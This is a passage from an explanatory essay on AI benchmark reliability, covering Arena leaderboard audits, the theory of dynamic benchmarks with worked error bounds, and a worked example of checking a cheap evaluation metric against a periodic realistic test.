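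The method has practical limits. The evaluator must be able to train the models, which rules out many commercial ones, and the largest model Zhang and colleagues used had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their approach also needs a set of practice examples, although *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that uses one example and the test questions. The resulting ranking is useful to someone who plans to adapt a model to a particular job, but the ordinary score is more useful to someone who will use the model as it comes.

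### Published audits

An audit lets outsiders find the gaps, though it doesn't shrink them. Singh and colleagues could count retired models because Arena had published much of its data. They found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while the site's official list of retired models had 47 names.

After the critique, the operators promised a public list of retired models and said that from July 2025 they would release all the votes behind the leaderboard, with the models' names. They share only some of the questions, so outsiders can recompute the ranking without getting the whole test. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also records changes in scoring, which helps readers avoid mistaking them for changes in the models. In October 2026, for example, Arena changed how it counts coding agents' failed commands, because its old rules had flagged some correct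 tests as failures and missed some real errors.

These records are also limited, because votes show which model won but not how many unpublished variants a company tried. Willison complained that Arena's first response to the critique did not address this point, and that withholding the discarded scores also hides useful evidence about how well companies build models.

### Benchmarks that change over time

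Some benchmarks grow harder as models improve. People find examples that the current model gets wrong and add them to the data, and developers train a new model on the result. Models therefore can't rely on old answers alone, but Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that progress can stall after three rounds.

The early rounds reduce error a lot. Suppose developers can always get the error down to 1% on the current data, and the final system takes a majority vote of three models. The first model is wrong on 1% of cases. Those failures make up half of the second round's data, so the second model can get at most 2% of them wrong without exceeding 1% error overall. The first two models are therefore both wrong on at most 2% of 1% of cases, or 0.02%. Similar limits apply to the other pairs of models. The majority is wrong only when at least two models are,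 which happens in at most 0.11% of cases. In general, if each model's error on the current data is ε, the vote's error is on the order of ε².

More rounds don't guarantee a better result. As the benchmark accumulates failures, each old batch becomes a smaller part of the data. With 100 equal batches, a model could get every example in one batch wrong and still have an overall error of only 1%. Shirali and colleagues prove that reweighting the batches doesn't solve this, because for any choice of weights there are cases where the error stays at the order of ε².

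Wrong labels make this worse, because collecting a model's apparent failures concentrates bad labels in the benchmark. If 1% of labels are wrong and a model makes real mistakes on another 1% of cases, about half of its apparent failures are labelling errors. Shirali and colleagues also studied a two-level design, which runs several of these collection processes and combines their models before collecting more failures. This design reduces the error to the order of ε³ but is much more complicated to organise.

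These proofs concern benchmarks that collect failures and use them for training. They don't apply to a test that replaces its items each month with a new random sample, but scores from different months of such a test may not be comparable. On Arena, the share of questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model retired early was never tested on the later mix. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one halfway through, while the questions were changing, altered the ranking of the others.

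### A cheap metric with a realistic check

Developers can tune to a fast metric and use a slower, realistic test only to check whether the fast one still predicts real performance, much as Waymo does with its simulations and its crash record.

Suppose the company with the cat-and-dog app chooses between versions using 10,000 website photographs. Every three months, it collects 4,000 new photographs from users and pays vets to label them. It then tests the latest version and the one from three months earlier on this batch, counting each dangerous mistake three times. Because both versions are tested on the same photographs, the company can measure the change to within about 1.5 points.

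Before starting, the company decides that the gain on users' photographs over any two consecutive quarters must be at least half the gain on website photographs. If it falls short of that by more than 2.1 points, the company drops the website metric. The 2.1 points are the margin of error for the two quarters combined (1.5 × √2).

| Quarter | Gain on website photographs | Gain on users' photographs | Required over two quarters | Achieved over two quarters |
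|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | | |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

In the third quarter, the result is 0.2 points short, which could easily be chance. In the fourth, it is 2.4 points short, so the company stops choosing versions by their website score. Developers may have started to exploit quirks of the website photographs, or may have run out of improvements that those photographs can reveal. Either way, the company can no longer learn much about its users from a three-point gain in the website score.

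The company can compute its new cheap metric on the users' photographs from the four finished checks. It has 16,000 of them, already labelled, and no longer needs to hold them back. The next quarterly check will still use a new batch.

The realistic test stays reliable because the company learns so little from it. If developers see only a yes-or-no answer each quarter on whether to keep the cheap metric, they have almost nothing to tune to. They would lose that protection if they used the vets' scores to pick between versions every week.

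The batch also has to be large enough. With 1,000 photographs instead of 4,000, the margin of error would double, and the rule would allow a shortfall of 4.2 points over two quarters. The company would save on vets' fees but would still be tuning to the website photographs at the end of the year.
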